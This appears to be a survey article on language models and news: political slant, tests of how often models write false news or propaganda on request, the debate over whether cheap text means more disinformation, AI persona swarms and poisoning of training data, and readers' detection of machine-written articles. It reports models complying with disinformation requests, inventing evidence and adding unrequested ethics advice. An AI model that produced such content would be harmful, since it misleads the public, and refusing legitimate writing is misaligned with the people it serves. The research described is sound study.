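A model has less room to slant a story when it summarises a full article. In a newer test by Kennedy and colleagues, the models tended towards centrist framing, and even summaries meant to be faithful often lost the lean of the original. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. These results don't necessarily conflict with a leftward shift in 2024, since the models, task and measures were all different. It is debatable whether a summary that removes an article's politics is neutral. For example, if a columnist called the fare rise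 a disgrace, a balanced summary of the column would be inaccurate.

All of these measures need somebody to decide where the centre is. Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, avoid much of that problem by testing for consistency. They give a model the same request about two subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, reads both answers and looks for differences in treatment, using a list of 38 techniques. It gives each pair one of three grades. The final score is the average grade as a percentage, and a higher score means more even treatment.

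GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47.4%. Grok 4.3 got only 25.2%, so a good score for one model doesn't mean that others from the same company will score well. In one example, when asked to criticise two religions, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point attack on Christianity but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam, and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own, and an ordinary reader wouldn't notice the difference because they never see both.

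This method still depends on choosing fair pairs. Gun control and gun rights, for instance, have different histories and different evidence behind them, so some difference in treatment may be justified. The judge was also one of the models being tested, though Phan and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same with other judges. The models were asked for arguments and criticism rather than news, which would give them less reason to take sides.

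The approach would be easy to apply to news, however. A tester could give a model the Port Ellery vote twice, once with five Democrats outvoting four Republicans and once with the parties reversed, keeping every other fact the same. If the fare rise is "pushed through" in one story and "approved" in the other, and this happens over many such pairs, the tester can conclude that the model is favouring a party without having to decide what a perfectly neutral story looks like.

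Developers can also reduce this kind of slant. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, with roughly 500 prompts aimed at balanced wording and another 500 at equal helpfulness. Its consistency score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, higher than that of any large model they tested. The training also made the model more willing to answer, so the improvement did not come from refusing both sides equally.

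A model can favour a country as well as the political left or right. *Do language models favor their home countries?* compares how four models rated world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it rated France's Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports on a study of two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, whose answers favoured Beijing more in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to Chinese state media in the training data. When they trained an open model further on such material, its answers became more favourable to the government.

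Both studies measured answers to questions, and rating a president is a different task from writing a news report. But if the same lean appears in news writing, a publisher that uses one model to report an event in several languages could unintentionally print a different slant in each.

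## Whether models write false news on request

Many language models will write a false news story if asked. Researchers test this by collecting false claims, asking models for text that supports them and recording the answers. Some recent commercial models usually decline or correct the claim, while others comply about nine times in ten.

### How the tests work

Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a news article that falsely says Port Ellery raised its bus fares to pay for the renovation of city hall. The model might refuse, write an article explaining that the claim is false, or write the requested article with a warning. It might also write the article without a warning and invent a leaked memo from the mayor as evidence.

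People or a second language model then sort the answers. The compliance rate is the share of requests that produce the false text, and the refusal rate is the share that the model refuses. The two often don't add up to 100%, because warnings, corrections and gibberish count as neither. Researchers also define these categories differently, so rates from different tests can't safely be compared.

The test ends when the model answers, and nobody publishes the article. Even a compliance rate of 90% therefore does not show how many such articles are in circulation, how many people would read one or whether they would believe it.

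### The first comparisons

The studies of GROVER and GPT-3 had shown that a model could write propaganda, but not how readily different models would do it. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2023) compared ten models: three sizes of GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2, Falcon, Vicuna, Mistral and OPT-IML-Max. The study used 20 false narratives taken from fact-checkers, four each on Covid-19, the war in Ukraine, health, American elections and regional subjects. One was that Covid-19 patients were paid actors. Each model wrote six articles per narrative, three from a title alone and three from a title and a paragraph of detail, for a total of 1,200.

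Two members of the research team read each of the 840 articles by seven of the models. They scored each article from 1 to 5 on how coherent it was, how much it looked like news, how far it supported or denied the narrative, and how many new arguments it offered for either side. They also noted refusals and warnings. Falcon refused 35 of its 120 requests and attached a warning to 11 articles. ChatGPT refused three and attached 12 warnings. The other five models did neither, although OPT-IML-Max often failed to produce a usable article. Vicuna and the largest GPT-3 were the most dangerous by the researchers' measure because they wrote convincing articles with new arguments. Across the models, the supporting details included invented names, events and statistics.

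GPT-4 rated the articles by the other three models and counted 42 refusals by Llama 2 in 120 requests. That figure is doubtful because GPT-4's counts for Falcon's articles were far from those of the human readers. GPT-4 counted 17 refusals and 52 warnings, while the human readers counted 35 refusals and 11 warnings.

The models were more likely to contradict well-known health hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, than regional ones, such as the claim that Nigerians could print their own voting cards. Vykopal and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text about the regional stories. If so, it would be easier to get a model to write an article supporting a new false claim than an old one, because nobody has debunked the new claim yet.

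These models are now obsolete, and their rates varied even then. ChatGPT refused or added a warning 25 times out of 120 in a March 2023 trial, but only 15 times in the final experiment a few months later.

### False stories about British elections

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) treats the news article as the first step of a disinformation campaign, followed by fake social media accounts, posts about the article and replies to those posts. The researchers wrote 2,200 prompts covering all four steps. Half concerned voting, such as a false change of polling date in a named town, and half concerned 50 real Members of Parliament, such as a false report of an arrest for drug possession. Only 400 prompts asked for news, and they asked for just the first two sentences of an article.

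Williams and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024). Overall, the models refused 12.4% of the prompts about politicians and 6.8% of those about voting. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts on either topic. The oldest models rarely refused, but the five oldest produced 83.5% of the answers that were incoherent or missed the point of the request.

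The three models that refused most often were more likely to refuse when the prompt called for a right-wing persona rather than a left-wing one, when the target was a woman, or when the target belonged to the Labour Party. Refusals like these are a biased safeguard, because they protect one party's politicians better than another's.

Williams and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions about elections. They conclude in their summary that the models that refused malicious prompts also refused harmless ones, which would suggest that refusals don't distinguish well between the two. Their detailed results don't fully support this. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered the harmless questions, and the refusals they examined came from models that lacked up-to-date information, which is a good reason not to give an election date, for example.

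### Small models and made-up headlines

By 2025 a person could run a fairly capable model on a gaming computer. In *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?*, McCutcheon and Brogly (2025) tested 14 such models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi, Granite, Mistral, Olmo and SmolLM families. They asked each model for 1,000 absurd fake headlines and 1,000 believable ones. The models refused 19 of the 28,000 requests (0.07%), and ten of those refusals came from Llama 3.2 3B. A headline took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to write.

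The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the prompts didn't contain any particular false claim and left the choice of subject to the models. Many of the headlines were about aliens and miracle cures, and one of the "believable" ones was about a new species of giant squid off Cape Town. The instructions also described the headlines as fictional, so they resembled a request a novelist might make. The study shows that the words "fake news" have little effect on these models, but not that the models would falsely accuse a real politician of a crime.

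### False articles in eight languages

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write an article in eight languages on each of 440 false claims. The claims had circulated in 2025 in places including Nigeria, Nepal, Iran and the United States. The main results cover GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, with further tests on Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B.

The models complied often for every country, but least often for claims about the United States. In a larger experiment, the researchers replaced the names in the claims with names from 195 countries. In English, Llama 3.3 complied with 65.6% of the prompts about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Compliance also varied by language. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the false articles requested about Cameroon in English and 93% of those requested in French, although both are official languages there.

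The subject of the lie made an even larger difference. In English, models complied with about 41% of requests for false claims about public figures and 88% of those about religious groups. Developers may have trained their models mainly to avoid defaming individuals, which would leave groups with less protection.

Some of this compliance was probably due to ignorance. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, so it could not have learned in training whether an event reported in 2025 had happened. The researchers also labeled responses only as complied or refused, which is too crude for some of the prompts. One prompt was for an article on how Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, had said that tariffs were a tax cut for Americans. If she did say it, a model could comply by accurately reporting a false statement, as political journalists often do.

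### The newest models

The broadest recent test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), covers social media posts rather than articles. Each week, the researchers' software collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments, extracts the claims, and selects 50 that would do serious harm if many people believed them. The researchers ask each model for a post supporting each claim, wording the request in four different ways. They don't score claims that a fact-check has found true, though some of the rest are misleading or unverifiable rather than plainly false.

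A judge model counts an answer as compliance if the post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. The July 2026 results cover 17 models, including these eight, from eight providers. The last column comes from a separate test with 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics.

| Model | Repeated or worsened the claim | Worsened it | Complied for a harmless fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
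| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 17.3% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 91% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% |

Refusals explain only part of the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but in 35.4% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. Claude Opus 5 wrote a post in 55.8% of cases and pointed out in 80.8% that the claim was false or questionable. The Ministral models, which are small models from the French company Mistral, usually added material. In an earlier run, one of them added a phrase about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original claim.

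A low score can also have little to do with safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly on the harmless facts because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with only 24% of requests about well-documented facts that are critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. A filter that Moonshot runs outside the model accounted for part of this low rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about the harmless facts but only 18% of those about the critical ones. A newsroom would have trouble using either model to write true stories that are critical of China.

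The judge was a Mistral model and agreed with human readers 92.3% of the time. It evidently didn't favour Mistral's models, since they came last. The Decoder reports a similar order in a different test of models' answers to questions touching on Russian propaganda. Claude models led and Mistral's finished in the bottom third, although the judge in that test was a Claude model.

A model that readily writes a false post will probably write a false article too, but Quelle and colleagues didn't test that. They also tested only in English. None of these results cover the newest models of late 2026.

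### What developers forbid, and what they test

Most large developers prohibit this kind of use. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), nobody may use Claude to run deceptive political campaigns or spread misleading information about voting. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rules out targeted or large-scale manipulation. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found election policies at several smaller companies, including Mistral, but no clear ones at xAI. Mistral's results in InfoOps Bench show that a developer's policy does not guarantee how its models behave.

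OpenAI bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, as Bernard reports, but seems open to other uses by campaigns. A model can't easily enforce a rule about scale by refusing requests, because the ten-thousandth version of a leaflet looks much like the first. The company has to watch what accounts do over time, and can then ban those that break the rule.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on such enforcement. When OpenAI lowered the priority of deception in its safety framework in April 2025, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Another researcher, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before a model's release. The second researcher has a point about testing, since a laboratory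 can count a model's refusals but can't measure the effects of a campaign that hasn't happened.

Anthropic tested its models in April 2026 with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations modelled on influence operations, the figures fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. Anthropic wrote the policy, chose the prompts and decided what was appropriate, so these scores measure how well the models follow its own rules. An outside test could produce different results.

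Whether a newer model appears more cautious than an older one may depend on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports fewer failures on election tests than for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Quelle and colleagues found Opus 5 less cautious on InfoOps Bench, where it complied with 13.2% of requests, compared with about 3% for Opus 4.8. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic used long conversations about elections, while InfoOps Bench uses single requests for posts about foreign propaganda.

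### The cost of refusing more

A developer could make a model refuse more requests for false news, but it would then also refuse some legitimate ones. Satirists write false news, fact-checkers and teachers need examples of it, and Vykopal and colleagues needed 1,200 false articles for research on detecting them.

Legitimate requests are also likely to be far more common than harmful ones. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 requests for news stories, and 100 of them come from propagandists. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest would block 90 harmful requests and 999 legitimate ones.

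Real filters have trouble meeting even that standard. Khan and colleagues ran their prompts through Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. It flagged 42.6% of the English prompts and 9.1% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Llama Guard has a category for defamation, but a false story about employment figures defames nobody and fits none of the other categories well.

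They then tried checking the facts first. Their system searched the web for five documents about each claim and let the model write an article only if the documents supported the claim. This sharply cut the number of false articles, but it also blocked many true ones. The model had written nearly all the true stories before the search was added. The system often rejected true claims because the evidence was incomplete, especially in languages with little material online.

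Khan and colleagues also ask whether models should write news at all. They suggest allowing it only when reliable sources confirm the facts, with wider access for verified journalists. The rule would stop much fabrication. But the first report of any event has no earlier report to confirm it, so whether a model could write it would depend on who counted as a verified journalist. A small paper in Cameroon would probably find it harder to qualify than The New York Times, and a search for confirming sources would also find less to support its stories.

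### Why slanted news gets through

All these safeguards work best when the request contains a recognisable falsehood, but a request for slanted news may contain none. A columnist, a campaign's press officer, a student or a propagandist could supply the true facts about the Port Ellery vote and ask, in the same words, for a version that favours the bus riders. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for much ordinary editing.

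One result in InfoOps Bench seems to point the other way. Of its four wordings, the one that asked for a rewrite produced the lowest compliance, and the plainest request produced the highest. But the researchers had selected the claims for their potential to do harm, so even the rewriting prompt contained something alarming, which a prompt about a council's decision on bus fares would not.

Refusals matter least with open models, which anyone can download. A commercial provider can add filters, look for suspicious patterns across requests and close accounts. With a downloaded model, requests never leave the user's computer, and the only barrier is whatever refusals the developer trained into the model. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit creating disinformation, but Meta cannot see what a downloaded copy writes.

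## The argument that cheaper text means more disinformation

Many researchers worry that language models will make propaganda so cheap to write that there will be much more of it, and that it will do more harm. The argument has four premises.

1. Language models cut the cost of writing.
2. Cheaper writing lets propagandists produce more text, in more languages, for more narrowly chosen audiences.
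3. Some of the extra text reaches readers.
4. Some of those readers change what they believe or do.

A model's willingness to write false or slanted news bears mainly on the first premise. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

### The case for a flood

The fullest statement of the argument comes from Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. It grew out of a 2021 workshop held by OpenAI, Georgetown's CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. A propagandist who uses a model still has to read its output and throw away the bad parts, so Goldstein and colleagues compare reviewing with writing. If running the model costs almost nothing, it saves money whenever

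posts a person can review in an hour ÷ posts a person can write in an hour > 1/p,

where p is the share of the model's posts that are usable. If only one post in five is usable, the model pays for itself as long as a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. That is a low bar.

With lower costs, more groups could afford influence operations, and existing operations could experiment more. Ben Buchanan of CSET, quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), said GPT-3 let operators "try a bunch of variants on a message and see what sticks". A website could also publish a different article for each kind of reader. Tailoring an article on the Port Ellery bus fares to five age groups, six districts and four languages would take 120 versions, which no propagandist would pay people to write. Goldstein and colleagues say the value of tailoring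 depends on how much more persuasive it makes an article, which they leave open.

Cheap original text could also make disinformation operations harder to detect. Russian military intelligence ran a news site called Inside Syria Media Center, with invented journalists who submitted articles to real publications. The operation was exposed after an editor noticed that the invented journalists had plagiarised one another. Operators linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers for their own fake outlets, and some of the freelancers began looking into who was paying them. With a language model, operators can produce a new article for every invented journalist without hiring writers who might investigate them.

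The claim about languages is only partly true. Quelle and colleagues write that current models can produce persuasive posts in dozens of languages at little extra cost. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that models still do much worse in many African languages than in English, and that grammatical text can be politically tone-deaf. The shortage of data that holds models back in those languages also weakens moderation and fact-checking software, so a propagandist with clumsy text may also face weaker defences.

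### Plenty of supply, not much demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, accept that models make false content cheaper but doubt that this will have much effect. Extra supply matters only if people want more false stories than they can already find. Such stories are plentiful and usually free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small, very active group reads most of them. Its members differ from other users in their low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to false stories. Someone who wants to read that the Port Ellery council is corrupt can already find a story saying so, probably won't be particular about the details, and would have no more time to read if there were ten times as many stories.

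Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better writing would help propagandists much. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Propagandists could already have made their work look more professional, and models help honest journalists too. The three researchers estimate that the appeal of misleading content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misleading content.

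To see where such a figure comes from, suppose a reader sees one false story for every 50 true ones. If models make true stories 10% more appealing, the reader might read five more of them. For false stories to gain five as well, their appeal would have to rise by 500%, which is 50 times the increase for true stories. This is a good reason to doubt that falsehood will crowd out the truth, but it doesn't show that the harm will stay the same. A reader who goes from one false story to two still sees mostly true stories but reads twice as many false ones.

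A model can write 120 tailored versions of an article but can't put each one in front of the right person. Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore see the cost of reaching people as the bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023) argues more bluntly that distribution costs far more than creation and that generative AI doesn't reduce the cost of distribution.

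The 2024 elections seemed to support the sceptics. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the large effects predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that there was no catastrophe but warns against mistaking that for stability. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

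### Answers to the sceptics

Limited attention can help a propagandist. Goldstein and colleagues note that many operations aim to distract people, not to convince them. If a scandal breaks and the operator fills the discussion with irrelevant quarrels, people spend less time on the scandal. They don't have to believe anything false for this to work, but they do have to see the material.

The sceptical evidence also comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025. That limits how many people online disinformation can reach directly, but those online include the journalists, politicians and religious leaders whose posts supply material for radio talk shows. A false story could reach listeners through them who would never see an online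 correction.

A more fundamental answer concerns AI personas, invented people whose accounts a model runs. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people on a large scale and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as speculative. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar idea its central case. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals in different voices, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can operate across several platforms.

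In Port Ellery, an operator with a swarm could influence opinion on bus fares without publishing another article. Two hundred invented residents could spend months discussing potholes and football in local online groups before some of them began to say, each in different words, that the fare rise is paying for city hall. The operator could see which wording gets sympathetic replies and have the others adopt it. A real resident would see what looked like many neighbours agreeing, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence.

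If using personas to spread disinformation works, it weakens the claim that distribution is a separate bottleneck, because a persona finds its audience by talking to people, so more text means more contact. It also doesn't depend on people looking for false stories.

Nobody has clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms of AI agents running influence operations at scale, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in October 2026. They describe four levels of increasing autonomy. At the first, people use models to write or translate messages. At the second, people direct a network of distinct personas. At the third, the agents adjust their messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers expect operations that combine people and models to come before full autonomy.

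One such mixture, which *Puppets or partners?* (2026) calls cyborg propaganda, uses no fake accounts. A central system writes a distinct message for each of thousands of real supporters, who post the messages from their own accounts. The volunteers distribute the messages for free, and their friends may well read them. This may be a legitimate way to campaign, and if so, a platform would find it awkward to ban.

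Some text may not need human readers. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats articles across hundreds of web addresses that few people visit. They infer that its main audience is the software that collects training data for language models. This software can process far more text than people can read, so the argument from limited attention applies to it only weakly.

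### What free text would save

Musser (2023) quantified the first premise in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. He gathered press reports on Russian operations, which paid staff between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected between 5 and 25 posts an hour. The average cost was 44 cents a post.

If a language model drafts posts and a person can review five in the time it takes to write one, each draft costs about 1 cent to generate and about 9 cents to review. If three drafts in four are usable, each usable post costs 10 ÷ 0.75, or about 13 cents. That saves roughly 70% compared with human writing, or about $3 million over ten million posts. Musser ran thousands of combinations of such assumptions and also got an average saving of $3 million, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's pay, so a model good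 enough to post without review would cut the cost to about a cent per post.

Providers can offset only part of this saving by catching misuse and closing accounts, because propagandists can switch to an open model. Musser calculates that if 70% of the open model's posts are usable and 75% of the provider's are, monitoring can add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the same campaign before switching becomes cheaper.

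All of these figures leave out the cost of distribution. An operation pays for both writing and distribution, so the overall percentage saving is writing's share of the budget multiplied by the percentage cut in writing costs.

| Writing's share of the budget | Saving if text is free | Saving if text is 70% cheaper | What the same budget buys if text is free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 1.1 times as much |
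| 50% | 50% | 35% | 2 times as much |
| 80% | 80% | 56% | 5 times as much |

(The last column assumes that distribution costs rise in step with output.)

Musser cites a report that the Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million in 2014, with half set aside for cash payments, probably the wages of its 600 staff. Some of the staff presumably did work other than writing, so writers' wages probably took up less than half of the budget.

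An operation that relies on advertisements or paid influencers belongs near the top of the table, because it needs only a few messages and spends heavily to get them seen. A crude network of bots that repeats one slogan saves almost nothing, because it hardly paid for writing before, though it could now vary the wording. A fake news site that publishes hundreds of articles and relies on search engines and sharing is probably near the bottom. So are personas that hold long conversations, since nearly all of their work is writing. These placements are guesses, because propagandists don't publish what they spend. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also warn that producing text cheaply in an experiment does not establish what a whole campaign costs.

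Part of distribution is now very cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that the text-message verification needed to open a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. If an American account lasts for 100 posts, verification adds about a quarter of a cent to each, far less than Musser's 44 cents for writing.

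But fake accounts don't guarantee real readers. Platforms also remove them, though unevenly. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tested purchased engagement in 2024. X removed half of the fake accounts that the researchers had identified, and most platforms struggled to remove them. About ten euros buys 90,000 views, but the views are fake. Getting the attention of real people is the expensive part, and the sceptics are right that cheaper articles don't do that by themselves.

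According to a 2022 study that the university cites, the same ten euros buys 200 fake comments, about five cents each. Crude text was already cheap before ChatGPT, so the largest savings should be on longer or more careful writing. Propagandists may not use language models even for that. Musser notes that a government department whose status depends on its headcount has little reason to replace its writers, and that Russia was slow to adopt faked video after analysts had predicted a wave of it.

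### Harm without persuasion

Disinformation might also do harm by making people distrust news in general. Goldstein and colleagues argue that even an operation that gets caught can make people suspicious of authentic sources, and that a distrustful society is slower to act together in a crisis. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust. Politicians can also benefit from this distrust by dismissing a true report as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

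This argument doesn't depend on the fourth premise, since nobody has to believe the false story. It may not depend much on the third either, because a person who has only heard that the internet is full of machine-written lies could become just as distrustful as one who has read some. In that case, warnings about disinformation would cause some of the distrust. Simon, Altay and Mercier caution that exaggerated warnings can reduce trust in accurate news.

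*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* gives some support to that concern. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on their reasoning. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did significantly reduce that influence. However, a reader could reasonably become warier of AI-generated information without trusting newspapers any less.

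Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that the liar's dividend is older than language models and depends more on partisanship than on technology. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues allow that distrust could also send readers back to outlets with a reputation to lose. That would help established newspapers and hurt small or new ones, including honest ones.

### What would count as evidence

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, call for researchers to judge these risks across the whole system and under a fixed budget. To test the argument about cheap text this way, researchers would measure how many real readers a propagandist can reach and influence for, say, $100,000, with and without a model. Until they can do that, each premise of the argument needs its own evidence.

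| Claim | What would support it | What would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models cut the cost of writing | Leaked budgets showing fewer paid hours per article | Reviewing and correcting take up the time saved |
| Cheaper writing means more text, languages and tailoring | Operators expand their output after adopting a model | Similar operators without models expand just as fast |
| The extra text reaches readers | Human readership rises with output | Output multiplies but the same small group reads it |
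| Some readers are moved | Lasting changes in belief or behaviour compared with a control group | Effects that disappear within days or never show up outside a survey |
| Distrust spreads without persuasion | Trust in accurate news falls after people encounter fakes they don't believe | People distrust the fakes but trust known outlets as much as before |

The fourth premise doesn't require machine-written text to be more persuasive than human writing. The argument still works if the text is equally persuasive and much cheaper, provided the third premise holds.

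## Whether readers and software can recognise machine-written news

Most readers cannot tell a machine-written news story from a human one just by reading it, while the best software usually can. Both findings concern who or what wrote the story, not whether it is true, though some of the research on readers mixes the two questions.

### The GPT-3 test

In 2020, Brown and colleagues ran the best-known test of readers when they introduced GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site Newser and had it write a story of about 200 words for each, with three example articles in the prompt. GPT-3 wrote five versions of each story, and a program kept the one closest in length to the real article so that nobody could pick the most convincing.

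About 80 people in the United States each read 25 articles, roughly half by GPT-3 and half by people, and rated them on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The middle option was "I don't know", and the researchers left those answers out of the score.

Half the articles were machine-written, so someone who guessed by tossing a coin would be right about 50% of the time. Someone who answered "human" every time would also score 50%. A score near 50% is therefore no better than guessing who wrote the articles.

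The readers averaged 52% accuracy, with a plausible range of 49% to 54%. To check that people were making an effort, Brown and colleagues gave another group articles by a deliberately bad model, which was small, had no examples in its prompt and chose its words more randomly. That group scored 86%. Other groups read articles by smaller versions of GPT-3.

| Writer of the machine articles | Parameters | Correct answers |
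| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberately bad model | 160 million | 86% |
| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | 76% |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 62% |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 55% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 52% |

Readers spent longer on the articles by larger models, so the falling scores probably don't come from carelessness.

A longer story gives a model more chances to repeat or contradict itself, so the researchers ran a second test with 12 world news stories from Reuters, using one example article in the prompt instead of three. GPT-3's versions averaged about 500 words. Readers saw each article in three stages and answered comprehension questions, which were meant to make them read closely. Their accuracy at telling machine-written from human-written articles was 88% for the bad model and again 52% for GPT-3, with a wider plausible range this time of 48% to 57%.

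The quiz was easier than ordinary reading because the participants knew to look for machine-written text, a warning most newspaper readers don't have. But it was also harder, because they saw only a title, a subtitle and the text, and were told not to look anything up. A careful reader at home could check whether another outlet had the same story.

### The hardest and easiest articles

Only 12% of answers were right for GPT-3's article about the United Methodist Church, the hardest in the quiz. Guessing would have given about 50%, so something in the article must have made readers think a person wrote it. It looks like news, with Washington Post quotations, a membership figure of 12.5 million and dates for earlier disputes.

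The article's content is much worse. It first describes the new denomination as conservative, then says its founders are the people who opposed stricter rules against same-sex weddings. It also says that a group left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, but that church merged with the Methodists that year. A reader could have caught the contradiction by following the argument, or the historical error by knowing some church history, but few seem to have done either.

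The article that was easiest to recognise as machine-written was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, who had pledged to wear the same tuxedo to every awards ceremony. GPT-3's text said he had worn a paper bag over his head at the Golden Globes, and described the television presenter Megyn Kelly telling him three times in a row that he could change his mind. The repetition is obvious even to readers who know nothing about the subject, but only 61% of answers were right.

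The 61% may also be luck. Roughly 35 people judged each machine-written article, and if all of them had guessed, the best result among 25 articles would typically have been about 65%. The 12% is far too low to be luck. The test therefore gives good evidence that writing that resembles a newspaper's misleads people, but much weaker evidence that clumsy writing alerts them. These explanations are inferred from the articles, because the researchers did not systematically ask readers for their reasons.

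Brown and colleagues list factual errors, repetition, non sequiturs and odd phrasing as signs of machine writing, and add that readers often miss them. Newer models make these mistakes less often, so the signs are probably even less useful now.

### Judging origin and judging truth

A story about the Port Ellery bus fares could be true or false, and a person or a model could have written it.

| | True story | False story |
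| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a person | A reporter's account of the vote | A propagandist's claim that the fares will pay for city hall |
| Written by a model | A report generated from the minutes | The same claim, generated from a prompt |

Recognising whether a machine or a person wrote a news article is a different skill from recognising whether the article contains misinformation, and someone could be good at one and hopeless at the other.

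Visitors to JudgeGPT, a research website, read a short news text and use separate sliders to show whether they think a person or a machine wrote it and whether they think it is real or fake. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,438 judgments by 504 participants. The texts came from some human sources and seven models, all dating from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and small open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

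Participants recognised 58.4% of the machine-written texts as machine-written and 68.1% of the fake texts as fake. They were worst at identifying the origin of true machine-written texts, recognising only 44.6%, compared with 58.6% of false ones. Perhaps people treat a doubtful claim as a sign of machine writing. If so, they would tend not to recognise the accurate machine-written reports that newspapers publish as machine-written.

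These percentages are weak evidence of whether readers can recognise machine-written news. In the GPT-3 quiz, half the articles were machine-written, but at least 2,355 of the 2,438 judgments here concerned machine-written texts. Someone who called everything machine-written would have scored about 97% without being able to tell the difference. The 58.4% therefore mostly shows how often people chose "machine". A matching figure from a good number of human-written texts would be needed to show whether they chose it for the right texts.

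The numbers are also not quite consistent. Participants were right about origin in 47.8% of their faster judgments and 56.4% of their slower ones. There were about as many faster judgments as slower ones, so the average should be near 52%, well below 58.4%.

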